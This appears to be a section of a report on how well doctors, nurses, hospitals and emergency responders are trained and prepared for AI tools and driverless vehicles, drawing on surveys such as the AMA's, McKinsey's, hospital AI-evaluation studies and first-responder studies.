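In the association's survey, 72% of doctors picked at least one AI use from a list of 17 as part of their practice. The association's summary puts the share who use AI at work at more than 80%, but that includes another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The 72% is a large rise from 48% in 2024, although the list has grown since then. Most doctors used AI for reading and paperwork, such as summaries of medical research (39%). Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, where a wrong suggestion can be most dangerous.

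The association also asked how much AI training doctors had received from each of several sources, including medical school, professional societies and employers. Twenty-seven per cent had received none from any source. Of the rest, only 11% had received "a lot" from any source, which is

0.73 × 0.11 ≈ 8% of all doctors.

The question did not cover hours of training, so a doctor who had watched one short video could count as trained. About 92% wanted more training. The most popular option was to include it in training on the hospital's record software, and the least popular was to get it from AI companies.

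Doctors also ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of doctors put them at the top. Random rankings would average 4.0, so doctors did prefer these rules, but not overwhelmingly. Monitoring of tools after launch, including reports of harm, came second at 3.4. These answers show what would persuade doctors to use AI, which may differ from what would help them when it fails.

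### Nurses

Three American surveys from 2026 disagree about how many nurses use AI. The *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) by Incredible Health, a company that helps hospitals hire nurses, is based on answers from 2,240 nurses. HLTH (2026), a health-industry events company, published further results from the same survey. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports a survey by a website for nurses, and *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports one by the consulting firm McKinsey.

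| Survey | Nurses who use AI | Training | Say in choosing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incredible Health | 44%, regularly | 46% had none in the past year | 8% say frontline staff are involved |
| *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* | 25%, at work | 60% of users say their employer's training is inadequate | 19% say nurses have a real say |
| McKinsey | Over 75%, in daily work | 22% put lack of knowledge among their top three concerns | No figure |

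Differences in how the questions were worded and who answered them probably explain much of the gap. A nurse who looks something up in a chatbot once a shift might answer yes to one question and no to another. The surveys agree more closely on who makes the decisions, with few nurses reporting much influence over which tools their employers buy.

The surveys agree less on whether training is the main problem. McKinsey found that the share of nurses concerned about lack of knowledge had fallen from 36% in 2024, and concluded that trust was now the bigger barrier. But McKinsey asked what holds back adoption. A nurse can know how to use a tool without knowing how often it is wrong, and only the second helps when the tool fails.

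Incredible Health found that 24% of nurses with proper training saved more than an hour a day with AI, compared with 16% of those without. Training may have helped, but employers that train their staff well may also buy better tools.

Lansdowne, Sperling and colleagues (2026) surveyed nurses in one university-affiliated health system in the south-eastern United States for *Nurses' Perspectives on AI in Clinical Practice*. Most had little experience of either predictive or generative AI. Health systems like this one, where a first AI course would have to start with the basics, can be missed in national averages.

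The publisher Elsevier runs an international survey, *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026). According to Knowledgespeak's *Elsevier report highlights nurse exclusion in clinical AI adoption*, 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries responded. That is an average of 23 per country, too few to describe any one health service. Nurses again reported little involvement in decisions about AI. In *Clinician of the Future 2026*, 61% of them also reported seeing more patients, which leaves less time to learn or check a new tool. Respondents worried that clinicians rely too much on general AI tools that lack medical evidence. They may well be right, but Elsevier has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells specialised tools.

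### What hospitals check before staff see a tool

A hospital can spare its staff some of this work by testing a tool on its own patients first. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Paige Nong and colleagues used 2023 survey answers from 2,425 US hospitals to measure how many do this. According to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, 61% of hospitals had tested their predictive models for accuracy, and 44% had tested them for bias.

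*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) updated the figures for the US health department. In both years, the American Hospital Association sent the questionnaire to each hospital's chief executive and asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer, answer it. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Respondents reported what share of their models had been evaluated with data from "your hospital or health system".

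| Hospitals with predictive AI that had tested it | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Monitoring after launch, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitoring after launch, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |

Nong's results are best compared with the 2024 shares of hospitals that tested all or most of their models, which were 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Most of the gap between Nong's 61% and the 82% comes from the looser definition of testing behind the higher figure. The improvement is still substantial, especially for bias. Few hospitals reported testing none of their models, but 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias.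 If the person who knows most about a hospital's technology doesn't know, a nurse on the ward is unlikely to know either.

Hospitals with fewer resources test their AI models less. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals, down from 44% a year earlier. Independent hospitals were also less than half as likely to use predictive AI, so many fewer of their staff encounter an untested model than these percentages suggest.

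The questionnaire's wording may make hospitals in large systems look more thorough than they are, because a hospital could truthfully report testing if its parent company had checked the model on pooled data from all its sites. The Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy varied between hospitals in the same network, so a pooled test might miss a site where the model works badly. The questionnaire also did not cover whether hospitals passed the results on to the doctors and nurses who see the scores.

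Non-response could matter as well. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for size, ownership and other recorded characteristics, but hospitals that take more interest in technology may have been readier to reply. Suppose that the 49% that did not answer tested their models half as often. The share that tested all or most models for accuracy would then be

0.51 × 71% + 0.49 × 35.5% ≈ 54%.

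Hospitals now also have to test generative AI, which writes text. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025, a response rate of 55%. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations, and a third of hospitals used AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses. The study did not measure testing. A written summary can't be given a single accuracy score as a sepsis alert can, so hospitals will probably find these tools harder to check, and the staff who read the summaries may have to do more of the checking.

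### Police, fire and roadside crews

The largest survey of responders, reported in *Do first responders trust connected and automated vehicles (CAVs)?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), received 1,049 usable responses from police officers, firefighters, ambulance crews, tow operators and others across the United States. Of these respondents, 82% had received no safety training on connected or automated vehicles, a category that included driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars. About 41% reported having little knowledge of these vehicles.

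Most of the answers arrived within a week in July 2022, before robotaxis had spread much beyond a few cities, so the figure is out of date. Waymo says it has trained at least 35,000 responders, which would be roughly 2% of the country's police officers and firefighters, though most of the country's total of about 1.7 million work in places without robotaxis.

Liu and colleagues recruited through the Emergency Responder Safety Institute, which had more than 10,000 responders on its contact list. If everyone on the list received the questionnaire, no more than about 12% replied. People in a safety-training network have probably had more training than their colleagues, so the share of all responders with no training may have been higher than 82%.

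The same responders had little trust in driverless cars. Only 3% would trust one more than a human driver to pass an incident scene, and 44% did not trust them at all. Among the agencies, highway and public works crews trusted them least. These opinions came mostly from people who had never dealt with a driverless car, and they don't show how the cars behave. They still matter to a company that needs an officer to follow its instructions in an emergency.

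Police officials told the Police Executive Research Forum (2025) that driverless-car companies generally did a good job of contacting them. Waymo's outreach team typically demonstrates its cars to local crews before opening a service to the public, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. This provides training where the cars will operate, but it also lets the company decide which agencies to include.

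In November and December 2023, Trefz and colleagues held hour-long online interviews with 17 people from ten organisations, including highway patrols, vehicle companies and government agencies. Almost all knew driverless vehicles well. The exceptions worked for HERO, a Texas transport department programme whose contractors change tyres, bring fuel and help to clear crashes on highways. No driverless-vehicle company had approached them about training, and their own programme had not discussed the subject. One described their knowledge as "Very basic… what is reported in the press."

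HERO crews often reach a stopped vehicle before the police do. They normally ask the driver for permission to move it, and they did not know whom to ask when there was no driver. They also face more legal risk because, as contractors, they lack the protection from lawsuits that police officers and firefighters have as government employees. Seventeen interviews can't establish how many roadside workers are in this position, but a survey sent only to police and fire departments would have missed these crews.

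The interviewees wanted a state agency to coordinate and standardise training, even if the companies delivered it. Texas law at the time barred state and local agencies from regulating driverless vehicles, so Trefz and colleagues suggested that the state "request" training from companies. The 2025 law requires a plan for responders but sets no standard for training them.

Responders also asked for changes to the cars. Trefz and colleagues describe a 2023 survey by Lee and colleagues in which responders wanted a large, easily reached button to switch off the automation. Some developers had fitted one to their early test vehicles. The responders' favourite ways for a car to show whether it was still driving itself were plain text in large letters and a raised hood.

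Some officers were willing to do more of the adapting themselves. The COPS Office (2025), a policing agency in the US Justice Department, described a project that surveyed 378 members of police and other responder agencies and also held focus groups. One participant thought officers directing traffic should be "at least trained somewhat in what that vehicle may be trying to sense". Another suggested giving officers standard equipment and gestures that self-driving vehicles could recognise. That could work well if every company trained its software on the same gestures. Otherwise officers would have to learn different gestures for different makes of car.

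### Feeling prepared and being prepared

After their 2024 meeting of responders and companies, Trefz and colleagues sent an exit survey to the 50 participants, and the 17 who replied rated the event 4.82 out of 5. The organisers asked about the speakers, the hotel and the lunches, but not whether anyone felt readier to deal with a driverless car. One participant wrote that the industry sometimes took over the conversation and that response scenarios became a lower priority. Another wanted more kinds of responder to be included, not only police. These comments are more useful than the score, which mainly shows that the people who replied enjoyed the event.

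Even a direct question about readiness would have measured only how ready people felt. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of doctors were concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, 40% were concerned about their colleagues, and 28% were concerned about themselves. Since most of these doctors are also colleagues of other doctors, many are probably too confident about their own skills or too pessimistic about everyone else's.

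Airlines have to document pilots' training, so their records largely show what training pilots have had. Surveys are more useful for finding out what pilots do not understand. In a 1989 NASA study, Earl Wiener found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots were still being surprised by the automation after more than a year on the aircraft. Today's pilots have spent more of their careers with computerised cockpits, but the computers also do more, so the share could now be higher or lower.

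In Casner and colleagues' simulator study, the seven pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument readings did no better than the other nine when the instruments failed. A survey alone would have made those seven look better prepared. The group was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 73% of American doctors who have had some AI training are ready for a tool that goes wrong.

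Surveys could come closer to measuring readiness by asking questions whose answers can be checked. A hospital could ask its staff how many of every 100 sepsis patients its alert misses. At the University of Michigan, the alert missed 67. A nurse there who guessed 10 would be relying on the alert far too much, even if the nurse felt well prepared.
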